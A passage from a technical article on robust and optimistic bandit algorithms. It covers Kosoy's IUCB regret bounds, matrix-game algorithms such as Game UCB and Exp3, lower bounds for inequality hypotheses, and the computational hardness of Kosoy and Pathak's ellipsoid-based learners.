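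The figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. The trapped arm's expected reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 below the other arm's 0.3, so the median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent quickly learned which arm was better, then avoided it for the rest of the run in case it was trapped.

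This agent takes the action with the highest worst-case value and breaks ties at random. It puts safe and risky worlds into one set and takes the minimum over both, so it has no promising hypothesis to test and does not explore optimistically. The experiments therefore test the pessimistic part of the theory, but not the argument that an optimistic hypothesis is either rewarded or refuted.

An optimist would treat "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses. Once it knew which arm was better, it would act on "safe", which promises 0.7, until a payment of −1000 refuted it. In a risky world, it would pull that arm about 63 times on average in the first 100 rounds, for an expected regret of about 610, much like the Bayesian with the wrong prior. In a safe world it would lose almost nothing. The comparison changes over longer runs, because the optimist's losses end with the first catastrophe, which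 comes after 100 pulls on average, with an average regret of 960. The maximin agent keeps losing 0.4 a round in a safe world, and its regret passes 960 after 2,400 rounds.

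## Regret bounds for bandits with credal sets

When outcomes are random, a single outcome rarely contradicts a hypothesis, so the proof that each failed prediction removes a dimension no longer works as it stands. In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy adapts the idea with an algorithm called IUCB, for "imprecise UCB", which compares hypotheses with the average of many outcomes. Its regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms. The algorithm requires each hypothesis to be a set of linear equations about the average outcome.

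### What the hypotheses may say

In the traffic-light example, a third road crosses both the road to the beach and the road to the cinema. Let $y_B$, $y_C$ and $y_T$ be the day's trips on the beach road, the cinema road and the crossing road, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A hypothesis consists of two numbers, $\theta_L$ for leisure trips and $\theta_T$ for trips on the crossing road, and requires that

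$$\mathbb{E}[y_B+y_C]=\theta_L,\qquad \mathbb{E}[y_T]=\theta_T.$$

Neither equation restricts how leisure drivers split between the two roads.

The best light settings depend on the two totals. Under the settings described earlier, leisure drivers wait an average of 7.5 seconds on the beach road or 20 on the cinema road, and drivers on the crossing road wait 12.5 seconds at the two junctions together. If $\theta_L$ is 0.6 and $\theta_T$ is 0.4, the worst-case average wait is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 17 seconds. Shortening the cinema road's red light from 60 to 30 seconds cuts this to 10.5. But if $\theta_L$ is 0.1 and $\theta_T$ is 0.9, the same change increases the worst-case average from 13.25 seconds to 14.25, because drivers on the crossing road wait longer.

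The city can learn the totals easily, because the lights don't appear in the equations and every day's traffic counts are equally informative. Kosoy also gives a medical example in which the choice of arm affects how much is learned. Each month a doctor chooses doses $x$ of several drugs for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. The probability of A is $f(x)+\theta g(x)$, where the doctor knows the functions $f$ and $g$ but not the patient's $\theta$. Four similar formulas, one for each combination of A and B, give the probability of C, and each has its own unknown number. Nothing restricts B, which may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. At doses where $g(x)$ is close to 0, the doctor learns almost nothing about $\theta$.

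The thesis makes four assumptions.

1. A hypothesis restricts only the expected outcome of each arm. The adversary may use any distribution with a permitted expectation.
2. The permitted expectations are all the points in the outcome set that satisfy certain linear equations.
3. A small change in the outcome changes the reward by at most a proportional amount, and the reward for an average outcome is never higher than the average of the separate rewards.
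4. Each hypothesis is a vector in a space of finite dimension $D_Z$, and the equations are linear in this vector too. Every hypothesis permits at least one expected outcome for every arm and imposes the same number of independent equations, $D_W$.

In the traffic example, $D_Z$ is 3 (two unknown totals and a constant) and $D_W$ is 2. The equations can depend on the arm in any continuous way.

The second assumption is the most restrictive. If the agent observes only its reward, a linear equation either fixes the expected reward, as in an ordinary bandit, or leaves it open, so the hypothesis "this arm's expected reward is at least 0.6" is not allowed. The agent can partly get around this by also recording the square of each reward. For example, with rewards between −1 and 1, "the expected squared reward is 0.25" is a linear equation about what the agent records, and it guarantees an expected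 reward of at least −0.5.

### One cycle of IUCB

IUCB measures how badly an average outcome fits a hypothesis. For a given arm and average outcome, we define a hypothesis's mismatch as the distance from its vector to the nearest vector whose equations that average satisfies exactly. Kosoy slightly enlarges the space of hypotheses to make this distance well behaved. The algorithm works in cycles.

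1. It picks the surviving hypothesis with the highest promise, and the arm that is best under it.
2. It pulls this arm, updates the average of the outcomes in this cycle, and finds the largest mismatch $\rho$ of any surviving hypothesis.
3. It repeats step 2 until, after $\tau$ pulls, $\sqrt{\tau}\,\rho \ge 2(D_Z+1)\,\eta$.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose mismatch exceeds $\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$ and starts a new cycle.

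The number $\eta$ is an allowance for noise. The adversary can change the distribution on every pull, but every expected outcome satisfies the true equations, so their average does too. The observed average differs from the average expected outcome by an amount of order $1/\sqrt\tau$. With a large enough $\eta$, the true hypothesis therefore very probably survives every cycle.

Suppose $D_Z$ is 3, $\eta$ is 1 and the largest mismatch settles at 0.4. The cycle ends after 400 pulls, when $\sqrt{400}\times 0.4 = 8$. The algorithm then keeps only hypotheses with a mismatch of at most $1/20 = 0.05$, an eighth of the largest mismatch. The hypothesis it acted on may be among them, because the cycle ends as soon as any surviving hypothesis fits badly enough.

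### Why an uninformative average costs little

A cycle can last a very long time if the average outcome keeps fitting all the surviving hypotheses. But one of these is the hypothesis the agent is acting on. If the average outcome fits that hypothesis, it must be close to an outcome the hypothesis permits, and every permitted outcome gives at least the promised reward. By the third assumption, the agent's average reward cannot then be much lower. While the cycle continues,

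$$\text{promise}-\text{average reward}\;\le\;4\left(\frac1S+1\right)\times\text{mismatch}\;<\;\frac{8\left(\frac1S+1\right)(D_Z+1)\,\eta}{\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where $S$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the geometry of the equations. Because the choice was optimistic, the true hypothesis promises no more than this one, so the same limit applies to the regret per round. It shrinks as the cycle gets longer. Over $\tau$ pulls, the total regret is at most of order $\sqrt\tau$.

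As before, the adversary can keep a false hypothesis from being refuted only by giving the learner nearly as much reward as the hypothesis predicts. Kosoy and Pathak make a similar point about their algorithm, which does not need to learn about kinds of outcome that the adversary never uses.

### Why informative cycles are few

In the noise-free model, one failed prediction eliminates a whole dimension of hypotheses. With noise, a completed cycle only narrows the set of surviving hypotheses in one direction, by a factor of at least $2(D_Z+1)$. Kosoy proves that narrowing a convex body this much removes at least $1/e^2$ (about 13.5 per cent) of its volume.

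The volume can't keep shrinking at this rate unless the set becomes very thin in some direction. Once it is thinner than about $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the horizon, the remaining uncertainty in that direction hardly affects the reward. The argument then continues with one dimension fewer, and this can happen at most $D_Z$ times. The number of cycles that matter is therefore at most about

$$6.9\,D_Z^2\,\ln\!\left(D_Z R\sqrt N\right),$$

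where $R$ is the length of the longest hypothesis vector. With $D_Z = 3$, $R = 4$ and a million rounds, this is about 580.

If there are $K$ such cycles, the square roots of their lengths add up to at most $\sqrt{KN}$. Multiplying this by the cost per cycle gives the main result of the thesis,

$$\text{Regret}(N)=\tilde O\!\left(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N + D_Z^2\,C\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms and $C$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The second term covers the last pull of each cycle, which the inequality above does not. One factor of $D_Z$ comes from the stopping rule and the other from the number of cycles. $R$ and $D_W^{5/6}$ come from the noise allowance $\eta$. The number of arms doesn't appear, because IUCB pulls only arms that are best under some hypothesis.

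### What $S$ and $R$ measure

$S$ measures how far the equations are from being tangent to the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes fill a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis permits only expected outcomes on a horizontal line 0.995 above the centre. The line cuts the disc in a chord about 0.2 long, and $S$ is about 0.1. The point (0.141, 0.99) lies in the disc, 0.005 below the line but 0.041 from the chord. An average outcome can therefore be very close to the line but eight times as far from any expected outcome the hypothesis permits, so the reward may fall further below the promised value. If the line only touches the disc, $S$ is 0 and this ratio has no upper limit.

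In many natural cases $S$ is not small. If there are finitely many outcomes and a hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, $S$ is 1. If it fixes the probabilities of $n$ logically independent events, $S$ is at least $1/n$.

Appel and Kosoy describe $R$ as a generalised condition number. It is large when the equations are much more sensitive to a change in the outcome under some arms and hypotheses than under others. Kosoy shows that some dependence on $R$ is unavoidable, using an example where each hypothesis has a narrow range of good arms. At the other arms, a large term dominates the part of the equation that distinguishes the hypotheses. The agent learns almost nothing from those arms, so it has to search for the good ones, much as it would search for a single rewarding arm among many. If the large term is of order $N^{3/2}$, the regret is proportional to $N$.

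In the medical example, $S$ is 1, $R$ is at most 12, $D_W$ is 5, and the five unknown numbers take up ten dimensions. Kosoy gives a version of the bound with explicit constants for finite outcome sets. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $R = 12$, this version drops below the trivial limit of $2N$ only after about 17 trillion rounds, which is more than a trillion years at one prescription a month. The theorem shows that this kind of problem is learnable and how regret grows, but it is little help in predicting how a doctor would fare in practice.

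The bound also isn't the best possible. For an ordinary linear bandit with $D$ features, it gives a rate of $D^2\sqrt N$, although $D\sqrt N$ is achievable. Appel and Kosoy removed the extra factor of $D$ for finite outcome sets with a different algorithm, which forecasts outcomes through a betting market. Each hypothesis bets against the market's odds, and the odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever the outcome. If a true hypothesis kept disagreeing with the odds, its wealth would eventually exceed that total, which is impossible.

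The market needs another bettor who profits when the odds overstate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from an arm that gives 0.8, while the market forecasts 0.9. The forecast is too high but still consistent with the hypothesis, so a bettor relying on that hypothesis has no reason to bet against it. In an ordinary bandit, accurate forecasts are enough to prevent this.

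### Logarithmic regret when hypotheses are far apart

In an ordinary bandit, regret is logarithmic if the best arm beats the others by a fixed gap. Kosoy defines the gap by comparing hypotheses. Suppose $\theta$ is true and $\theta'$ guarantees at least as much expected reward, but the best arm under $\theta'$ isn't best under $\theta$. The gap is the largest $g$ such that, for every such pair, the expected outcomes the two hypotheses allow for that arm are at least $g$ apart.

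If $g$ is positive, no average outcome fits both hypotheses, so the adversary cannot protect a misleading one indefinitely. Once the surviving hypotheses are close enough together, the one with the highest promise must recommend an arm that is truly best. The regret is then

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R^2S^{-2}D_W^{5/3}D_Z^4}{g}\,\ln N + D_Z^2\,C\right).$$

The condition is hard to meet. In the traffic example, the gap is 0 if the two totals can take any value, because hypotheses with almost identical totals can recommend different settings.

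### Games against an opponent

A repeated zero-sum game with unknown payoffs fits the same framework. An arm is a probability distribution over the agent's moves, and an outcome consists of both players' moves and the payoff. A hypothesis specifies the average payoff for each pair of moves but does not constrain the opponent's moves. Its promise is the value of the game, which is the highest average payoff the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

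O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, adapted UCB to this problem. Their algorithm, which Kosoy calls Game UCB, computes the average payoff for every pair of moves and adds a bonus that shrinks as the pair recurs. It then plays the randomised strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff in this optimistic table. If the agent has $k$ moves and the opponent $m$, the regret over $N$ rounds is at most

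$$1+2\sqrt{mkN\ln(2mkN^2)}.$$

The proof uses the same either-or argument. The value of the optimistic table is at least the true value of the game. If the agent's expected payoff against the opponent's actual strategy is lower than the table's value, the table must overstate the payoffs of action pairs that are likely to occur, and each occurrence reduces the bonus for that pair.

Posterior sampling, which works well in ordinary bandits, fails here. O'Donoghue and colleagues give an example in which the agent receives the following payoffs.

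| | Agent plays left | Agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays up | $r$ | 0 |
| Opponent plays down | 0 | −1 |

The agent knows that $r$ is either 1 or −1 and considers both equally likely. In fact $r = 1$, so the agent should always play left, and the value of the game is 0. The opponent knows this and always plays down. An agent that optimistically assumes $r = 1$ plays left and has no regret. A posterior sampler assumes $r = -1$ half the time, and in those rounds its best strategy is to play left or right with equal probability. It therefore plays right in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time, or about 250 over a thousand rounds. Because the opponent never plays up, the sampler never gets evidence against the pessimistic hypothesis $r = -1$ and keeps losing at this rate.

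Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, ignores the opponent's moves and gradually favours whichever of its own moves have given high rewards. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{kN\ln k}$, which doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has, so its guarantee is better than Game UCB's. Exp3 also exploits weak opponents. Against someone who plays scissors 60 per cent of the time and rock and paper 20 per cent each, it learns to play rock and wins 0.4 per round on average. Game UCB learns to play each move a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit but which wins 0 per round on average.

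O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the algorithms on a random game with ten moves for the agent and five for the opponent, averaging over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds. In one test, the opponent changed its strategy at random every 50 rounds and kept it fixed in between. In the other, the opponent knew the payoffs and the agent's strategy and always played the response that was worst for the agent.

| Algorithm | Mean reward, changing strategy | Negative rewards | Mean reward, worst response | Negative rewards |
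|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game UCB | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| Ordinary UCB | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |

Ordinary UCB, which treats the opponent's moves as random noise, earned the most when the opponent wasn't trying to harm it, but lost in every round against one that was. Game UCB's guarantee reduced its reward in the first test to about a fifth below ordinary UCB's.

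The theory doesn't yet explain why Game UCB often beats Exp3 in experiments. IUCB's regret is logarithmic if the possible payoff tables have a positive gap, but the bound for a three-by-three game includes a factor of about 256,000, which is then divided by the gap. O'Donoghue and colleagues conjecture that logarithmic regret against every opponent is impossible in general. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) shows that Game UCB can have regret of order $\sqrt{N\ln N}$ even without noise, in a two-by-two game with payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The paper's own algorithms have regret of order $(\ln N)^2$ on the same game.

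### Why inequalities are harder to refute

In Kosoy's second noise-free model, the hypotheses are inequalities. Arms and hypotheses are both vectors of length 1, and under hypothesis $h$, arm $a$ gives a reward of at least $h\cdot a$. The arm that points in the same direction as $h$ therefore gives a reward of at least 1 if $h$ is true. The agent observes only the reward.

Suppose the adversary gives a reward of 0.99 whenever the true hypothesis guarantees at most 0.99 for the chosen arm. An agent that receives 0.99 can then discard only the hypotheses that guarantee more than 0.99 for that arm. These hypotheses lie within about 8 degrees of the arm, so they form a small cap on the sphere of hypotheses. The agent loses 0.01 on every pull until it chooses an arm within about 8 degrees of the true hypothesis, and it has to cover the sphere with such caps to be sure of finding one.

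In two dimensions, the sphere is a circle, each cap covers about 16 of its 360 degrees, and 23 pulls are enough. In three dimensions, a cap covers 0.5 per cent of the sphere, so the agent may need at least 200 pulls. In ten dimensions, it may need about 350 million. In general, if the adversary holds back $\varepsilon$ per round, the number of pulls is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$, where $d$ is one less than the number of dimensions.

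If the hypotheses were equations, so that arm $a$ paid exactly $h\cdot a$, ten pulls of linearly independent arms would be enough in ten dimensions. A reward of 0.99 would refute every hypothesis that predicted any other reward. The remaining hypotheses would lie in a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and each further independent pull would remove another dimension. With inequalities, a failed prediction still refutes the hypothesis that made it, but hypotheses a little further away usually remain consistent with the reward, so the pull rules out only a small cap of hypotheses and removes no dimension.

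Theorem 7.2 of Kosoy's thesis carries this over to random outcomes. An inequality can be written as an equation with an extra term for the slack, the amount by which the guarantee is exceeded. In the theorem, the slack appears only as the probability of a special outcome, which is at most about $3\alpha$ per round for a small number $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is far below $1/N$, the agent will probably never see the special outcome, and the equations are no more useful to it than inequalities. For arms in $D \ge 4$ dimensions, the average regret of any policy over randomly chosen true hypotheses is then at least of order

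$$e^{-3\alpha N}\,N^{\frac{D-3}{D-1}}.$$

The exponent approaches 1 as $D$ grows. When $\alpha$ is negligible, the regret over a million rounds is at least about 11,000 for $D = 11$ and 95,000 for $D = 41$. At $D = 41$, making the horizon about a million times longer only halves the lower bound on regret per round.

This is consistent with the $\sqrt N$ bound for IUCB, because that bound contains $1/S$ and $S$ is of order $\alpha$ here. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the equations come closer to being tangent to the outcome set. The theorem also implies that in any bound of the form $f(1/S)\sqrt N$, $f(1/S)$ must grow nearly as fast as $\sqrt{1/S}$ or faster. IUCB's bound is proportional to $1/S$, so the best possible dependence on $S$ is still unknown.

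The difficulty also requires many arms. With few arms, an algorithm such as Exp3 has low regret whether the hypotheses are equations or inequalities. Appel and Kosoy found that low regret is also possible with inequalities in some larger problems. They study episodic decision processes in which a hypothesis specifies a recommended action for each state and step, and gives only a lower bound on the average of the reward plus a value assigned to the next state. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but each inequality concerns a single action in a single state. Their algorithm's regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, with a factor that is only polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

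## Computing the optimistic choice

An optimistic agent has to find the most promising surviving hypothesis before it can act on it. This is easy with UCB, which needs only one score per arm. When the states and actions fit in a table, extended value iteration does the search one state at a time. In other problems, the search can take too long for any computer, even when the agent needs few observations to learn.

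### Too many corners

In a linear bandit, the agent can still calculate any one arm's score (its estimate plus its bonus) from a formula, but there may be too many arms to check them all. Suppose the arms fill a cube, with each of $D$ features ranging from −1 to 1. The score is a convex function of the features, so its highest value lies at one of the cube's $2^D$ corners. With 30 features there are about a billion corners, and with 100 about $10^{30}$. An agent that moves from corner to corner for as long as the score rises can get stuck at one that scores higher than its neighbours but isn't the best.

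*Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard for the cube and for a family of rounder shapes. A fast algorithm for it, meaning one whose running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, would therefore give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The problem is easy if the arms form a shape with few corners. It is also manageable if they fill an ellipsoid centred at the origin, and the paper gives two algorithms for this case that work in more than a thousand dimensions.

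Settling for a nearly maximal score doesn't help much. Suppose there is one feature with true weight 1, and the two arms have feature values 0.9 and 1. An algorithm that guarantees only 90 per cent of the highest score may pick the worse arm every round, losing 0.1 each time. To keep regret of order $\sqrt T$, the error has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

The usual workaround changes the set of hypotheses. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration with Full-Bandit or Partial Linear Feedback* (2020) describes how Dani, Hayes and Kakade replaced the ellipsoid with a skewed octahedron large enough to contain it. An octahedron in $D$ dimensions has only $2D$ corners, and the most promising hypothesis is always at one of them. The agent finds the best arm for each corner as if that hypothesis were true. For the cube, this is easy because each feature should have the same sign as its weight. With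 100 features, the agent checks 200 hypotheses instead of $10^{30}$ arms. The larger set increases the bonus by a factor of up to $\sqrt D$, which makes the regret bound about ten times larger.

In these problems, only the optimistic step is hard. Bubeck (2016), in *bandit theory part ii*, points out that posterior sampling only requires finding the best arm under one hypothesis each round, provided the agent can draw from its posterior efficiently.

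### Remembering outcomes instead of hypotheses

In a robust bandit, calculating a single arm's score already requires a search, for the worst outcome that a hypothesis permits. IUCB has to combine this with a search over hypotheses and arms, and Kosoy's thesis gives no fast way to do it. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case. The arms fill a ball and so do the outcomes, and the reward is a linear function of the arm and the outcome. As with IUCB, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations

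$$Cy + Bx + d = 0$$

that the expected outcome $y$ of arm $x$ must satisfy.

For example, let an arm be a number $x$ between −1 and 1, let an outcome be a point $(y_1, y_2)$ in a disc of radius 1, and let the reward be $y_1$. The true hypothesis is $y_1 + y_2 = x$. The best arm is $x = 1$, which guarantees a reward of at least 0, because the worst outcome satisfying the equation for that arm is (0, 1).

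The learner writes each round as one vector, $(1, x, y_1, y_2)$, instead of keeping a list of candidate equations. A linear equation that holds for two such vectors also holds for every weighted sum of them. So, leaving noise aside, the learner treats an outcome as possible only if its vector is a weighted sum of vectors already seen.

Suppose the learner pulls arm 1 and sees (0.6, 0.4), then pulls arm 0 and sees (0.2, −0.2). Weighted sums of these two vectors give exactly one possible outcome for each arm, with a reward of $0.2 + 0.4x$. Arm 1 appears to guarantee 0.6, but it actually guarantees 0. The score is too high because the learner has left out permitted outcomes that it hasn't seen, and leaving outcomes out of a minimum can't lower it. This makes the learner optimistic without comparing hypotheses.

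The learner pulls arm 1 again. If it gets 0.6 or more, it has done at least as well as it predicted. If it gets, say, (0.1, 0.9), that vector is not a weighted sum of the earlier ones, so the learner adds it to its collection. The three vectors now generate everything the true equation allows, and the scores equal the true guarantees. The learner can get a new vector of this kind at most $q$ times, where $q$ is the number of coordinates in a vector (4 in this example).

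### Blocks of equal length

With noise, almost no outcome is an exact weighted sum of earlier ones. Kosoy and Pathak therefore have the learner average the outcomes over blocks of $n$ pulls, and allow some leeway by keeping an ellipsoid of vectors,

$$E = \{w : w^{\top}V^{-1}w \le 1\}.$$

The matrix $V$ starts as the identity divided by $n$, which makes $E$ a ball of radius $1/\sqrt n$. Each block then goes as follows.

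1. For every arm $x$, the learner treats as possible the outcomes $y$ for which $(1,x,y)$ lies in $E$. If some arm has no possible outcome, it picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
2. It pulls this arm $n$ times and averages the outcomes to get $\bar y$.
3. If $\bar w = (1,x,\bar y)$ lies outside $E$, it adds $\bar w\bar w^{\top}$ to $V$. Otherwise it changes nothing.

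Confidence Ball updates its matrix in nearly the same way, but its update shrinks an ellipsoid of hypotheses. Here the inverse of the matrix defines the ellipsoid, so the update stretches the ellipsoid towards the new vector.

A block is informative if it changes $V$. If rewards span a range of 1, such a block may lose up to $n$ units of reward. But each one more than doubles the determinant of $V$, which can't happen often, for the same reason as in a linear bandit. Kosoy and Pathak show that there are at most $q(4 + 2\log_2 n)$ informative blocks, however long the run is.

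In an uninformative block, the average outcome is one the learner considered possible, so the average reward is at least the arm's score. That score is at least the true guaranteed value of the best arm, minus an error of about $1/\sqrt n$ for noise in the ellipsoid, so the learner loses at most about $\sqrt n$ over the whole block.

There are at most $T/n$ blocks without an update, so the regret over $T$ rounds is about

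$$n\log n + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

If we ignore logarithms, $n = T^{2/3}$ balances the two terms. For a million rounds, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 pulls. If we also ignore constants, about 13 blocks are informative and lose up to 10,000 each, or 130,000 in total. The other 87 lose about 100 each, or 8,700 in total. The logarithm still matters at this horizon, because blocks of 1,000 pulls would reduce the total loss from about 139,000 to about 41,000. The constants matter even more, because the exact limit for the four-coordinate example allows 122 informative blocks when there are only 100 blocks.

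### Ending blocks early

Fixed blocks waste pulls. If the average is far outside the ellipsoid after ten pulls, the learner still makes the remaining 9,990 before it reacts. Kosoy and Pathak's second algorithm can stop much sooner. It measures how unfamiliar an outcome is by

$$p(x,y) = w^{\top}V^{-1}w, \qquad w = (1,x,y),$$

and gives each arm the score

$$U(x) = \min_{y}\left[r(x,y) + \lambda\,p(x,y)\right],$$

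where $y$ ranges over all outcomes in the ball and $\lambda$ is a fixed positive number. The first algorithm leaves unfamiliar outcomes out of the minimum altogether. This one includes them but adds a bonus to their rewards, so they lower the score less than they should.

The size of the bonus also limits the regret. With high probability, an outcome's reward falls short of the arm's true guaranteed value by at most $c\sqrt{p}$, where $c$ depends on the dimensions and on logarithms of $T$. Since $c\sqrt p$ is never more than $\lambda p + c^2/4\lambda$, no arm's score is below its true value by more than $c^2/4\lambda$. If $V^*$ is the promise of the true hypothesis, it follows that for the arm with the highest score and any outcome $y$,

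$$V^* - r(x,y) \le \lambda\,p(x,y) + \frac{c^2}{4\lambda}.$$

Applying this to the average outcome $\bar y$ of a block of $n$ pulls limits the block's regret to $\lambda n\,p(x,\bar y) + nc^2/4\lambda$. The learner can calculate $n\,p(x,\bar y)$ after every pull, and ends the block as soon as it reaches 1. The block ends after two pulls if $p$ stays at 0.5, and after 10,000 if it stays at 0.0001. In both cases, the first term is about $\lambda$.

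At the end of a block, the learner adds $n\bar w\bar w^{\top}$ to $V$, which gives longer blocks more weight because their averages are more reliable. $V$ now starts as the identity matrix, and every completed block at least doubles its determinant, so there are only about $\log T$ blocks. The total regret is about $\lambda\log T + T/\lambda$, which is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms when $\lambda = \sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, 20 blocks add 1,000 each and the $T/\lambda$ term adds another 1,000, for a total regret of about 21,000, again ignoring constants. According to the paper's disclosure, GPT-6 Astra improved the bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$, working from the authors' accumulated notes.

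These problems include ordinary linear bandits, so no learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors. For ordinary linear bandits, the new bound avoids IUCB's extra factor of $D$. With its actual constants, however, the bound for the example $y_1 + y_2 = x$ drops below the trivial limit of $2T$ only after roughly 300 billion rounds.

### From a max-min problem to a single maximisation

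The learner still has to find the arm with the highest $U(x)$, and each $U(x)$ is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak remove the minimum by first writing the bonus as a maximum. For any vector $w$,

$$\lambda\,w^{\top}V^{-1}w = \max_z\left[z^{\top}w - \frac{z^{\top}Vz}{4\lambda}\right].$$

In one dimension, with $V = \lambda = 1$ and $w = 3$, the left side is 9. On the right, $3z - z^2/4$ is highest at $z = 6$, where it is also 9.

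The score is now a minimum over $y$ of a maximum over $z$. The expression is linear in $y$ and concave in $z$, so a minimax theorem due to Maurice Sion allows the two steps to change places. Once $z$ is fixed, the worst outcome is easy to find. Write the reward as $a^{\top}x + b^{\top}y$ and split $z$ into parts $z_0$, $z_X$ and $z_D$ that multiply the 1, the arm and the outcome. The outcome then enters only through $(b+z_D)^{\top}y$, which is lowest when $y$ points in the opposite direction to $b + z_D$ and has length 1. This leaves

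$$\max_x U(x) = \max_{x,\,z}\left[a^{\top}x + z_0 + z_X^{\top}x - \lVert b+z_D\rVert - \frac{z^{\top}Vz}{4\lambda}\right].$$

The learner can choose $x$ and $z$ together, with no inner search for the worst outcome. Because of the product $z_X^{\top}x$, the problem may still have several local maxima, so hill climbing can stop at one that isn't the best. But after one extra variable replaces the length $\lVert b+z_D\rVert$, the problem is quadratic and has six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have.

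*A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (Bienstock, 2014) gives a polynomial-time method for quadratic problems with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, at least one of which confines the variables to an ellipsoid. The solution is approximate, but the running time grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks. The learner can therefore set the error to $1/T$, which adds at most 1 to its total regret. For four coordinates and a million rounds, it has to solve about 80 such problems. Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments, so it isn't clear how long each would take in practice.

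Bienstock also notes that such problems become NP-hard if they may include any number of linear constraints. One quadratic constraint describes a ball, but a cube in 100 dimensions requires 200 linear ones.

### Small changes that make learning hard

Kosoy and Pathak show that several small extensions of their problem have no fast learner, optimistic or otherwise, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. A learner counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time and its regret is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. (If any regret below order $T$ were enough, a very slow learner could qualify by pulling arbitrary arms until enough rounds had passed to cover its computing time.)

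Most of the proofs concern planning, which means finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known. If planning is hard, learning is hard too, because a fast learner can be turned into a fast planner. The planner simulates the learner against an adversary that always picks the worst outcome under the known hypothesis, then takes the arm from a randomly chosen round. This arm is probably close to the best because the learner's regret per round is small.

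Planning becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A simplex is the natural choice when a pull has one of finitely many results, because the list can hold their probabilities. The proof uses the problem of dividing a network's points into two sides with as many links as possible between them. In the constructed bandit, each point has two outcome coordinates, and the arm and the hypothesis fix the difference between them. The reward is the sum of all the coordinates. The adversary minimises it by setting the smaller coordinate of each pair to 0, so the guaranteed reward is the sum of the absolute differences. To make that sum large, the agent must choose the sign of each point's difference, which amounts to putting the point on one side or the other. The proof relies on hypotheses built from difficult networks, so a typical problem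 with finitely many results may still be manageable. Appel and Kosoy give a better regret bound for such problems without analysing the running time.

Planning is also hard if the outcomes fill a ball but the arms fill a cube. Each corner of the cube represents one way of dividing the points. A simplex of arms avoids this difficulty because it has only one more corner than dimensions, so the agent can run Exp3 on the corners.

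A third extension keeps both balls but lets the arm change the outcome's coefficients in the equations, so each term is a product of an arm coordinate, a hypothesis coordinate and an outcome coordinate. Finding the best arm is then as hard as finding the largest clique (a group of points that are all linked to one another) in a network. This is true even when every arm has exactly one permitted expected outcome, so that the adversary has no influence on the expected reward. Kosoy's thesis allows equations of this kind, so IUCB's regret bound covers problems that no fast learner can handle.

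Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, the arms and the hypotheses are both groups of $k$ points. An outcome assigns each pair of points a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average over the pairs in the chosen group. The hypothesis for a group requires every pair in that group to have the number 1, so an agent that knows the true group chooses it and gets a reward of 1.

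Suppose the adversary shows the same network every round, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The surviving hypotheses are exactly the cliques of size $k$, and the best reward under each is 1. Acting on any of them would earn the full reward, whether or not it is the true one. After one round the learner has all the evidence it will get, but it still has to find a clique. With 100 points and groups of ten, there are about 17 trillion groups to consider, and choosing one that isn't a clique loses at least 1/45 per round. A device that instantly found the best arm for any given hypothesis wouldn't help, because the learner has no hypothesis to give it. Kosoy and Pathak leave open what other devices would be enough.

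## When the useful evidence lies where no hypothesis promises reward

Even with unlimited computing power, an optimistic agent can learn slowly, because it pulls only arms that are best under some surviving hypothesis. In the earlier bandit, one of $n$ arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. If we add an arm that always gives 0 but reveals which arm gives 1, an agent can find the rewarding arm by giving up 1 unit of reward. The optimistic agent never pulls the added arm, and with 1,024 ordinary arms it may lose 1,023 units before it finds the right one.

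The naming arm can identify the paying arm through its reward alone. In an example from *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014), the naming arm pays $1/(2k)$ when arm $k$ is the paying arm. Posterior sampling never pulls the naming arm either, because it always pulls the arm that is best under the hypothesis it has drawn.

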